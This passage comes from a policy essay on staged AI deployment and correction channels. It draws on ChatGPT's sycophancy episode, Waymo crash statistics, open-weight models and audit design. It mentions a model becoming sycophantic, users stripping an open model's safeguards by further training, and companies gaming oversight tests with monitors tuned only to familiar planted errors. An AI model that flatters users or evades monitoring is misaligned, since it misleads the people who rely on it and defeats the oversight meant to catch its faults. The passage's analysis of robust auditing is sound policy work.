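The disadvantage of a small release is that rare faults take longer to appear. At 7,100 outcomes a day, a fault that affects one in 100,000 would turn up about once a fortnight, and reviewers might dismiss it as a fluke. But developers rarely need hundreds of millions of users to find a common fault. One per cent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been about five million people, probably more than enough to notice that the model had become sycophantic.

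### The cost of waiting

OpenAI also argues that gradual deployment gets the benefits of AI to people, and any condition that delays a release delays those benefits. In the independent study of Waymo, its cars had about 2.8 fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers. If that difference applies everywhere, keeping the cars off the road causes crashes. Sataua reports Waymo's own figure of 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles.

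These averages are weak evidence about the freeway ban. Most of the miles were presumably on city streets, since Waymo's passenger service on freeways was new and had already stopped once. Results also vary by place. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rates were 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so results from older miles may not apply to the current system. Developers also update AI models often, so a good record may belong to a version no longer in use.

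The DMV made its ban less disruptive by limiting it to freeways. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

Sometimes waiting would still be a mistake. Suppose a medical AI tool would prevent 100 serious errors a week, and building correction channels would delay it by 12 weeks. The delay would allow 1,200 errors. Suppose also that the tool might have a hidden fault that would seriously harm 5,000 people without those channels and nobody with them. If the chance of such a fault is 10%, the delay prevents 500 harms on average and isn't worth it. It would be worth it only if the chance were above 24%.

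A limited release makes this choice less stark, because some patients could use the tool during the 12 weeks. Relaxing the condition in an emergency would also be reasonable if the exemption expires and someone outside the company approves it.

### Rivals and open models

A condition that binds only some developers may just move users to others. OpenAI's safety framework already allows an exception when competitors are less careful. Amadori wants restrictions to be global, and a national rule can't stop a company abroad from training or using a model there.

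Governments that control access to a large market still have some power over foreign companies. California can keep any company's driverless cars off its roads, and the EU can restrict models that foreign developers offer in Europe. Such restrictions won't affect a developer that doesn't need those customers. A country that believes it is in a race for military or economic power may also refuse to slow its own companies down, and the state cases don't show how to address that.

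A developer can't recall or supervise copies of an open-weight model. Manheim and Homewood point out that users can also remove the developer's controls by training the model further. They still accept releasing such models if the developer can argue, for instance, that foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits.

For ordinary uses, regulators could put the duty on whoever runs the model. A benefits agency that downloads a model can monitor its outputs, switch it off and keep records just as well as an agency that pays the developer for access. The duty wouldn't restrain someone who downloads the model to misuse it, so regulators would have to assess that risk before the developer publishes the weights.

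### Tests that become paperwork

Companies may learn to pass the tests without getting better at correcting mistakes. Manheim and Homewood warn that without outside review and a clear explanation of why safeguards are sufficient, claims of oversight are indistinguishable from "performative safety-washing". They also note that companies have reasons to hide failures or not to look hard for them.

The tests should therefore measure results. Outsiders could plant errors without warning and publish how many the monitors missed. If a company's allowed volume depended on its score, it would lose customers after a bad one, which would be harder to ignore than criticism in an annual report. Companies would still train their monitors to catch the usual planted errors, so testers would have to keep inventing new ones.

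Testers can also push an organisation in the wrong direction, as Michigan's auditors did when they criticised the unemployment agency only for finding too little fraud. A fair test would have planted both fraudulent and innocent claimants, had some of the innocent ones leave the agency's letters unanswered, and counted how many innocent claimants MiDAS accused.
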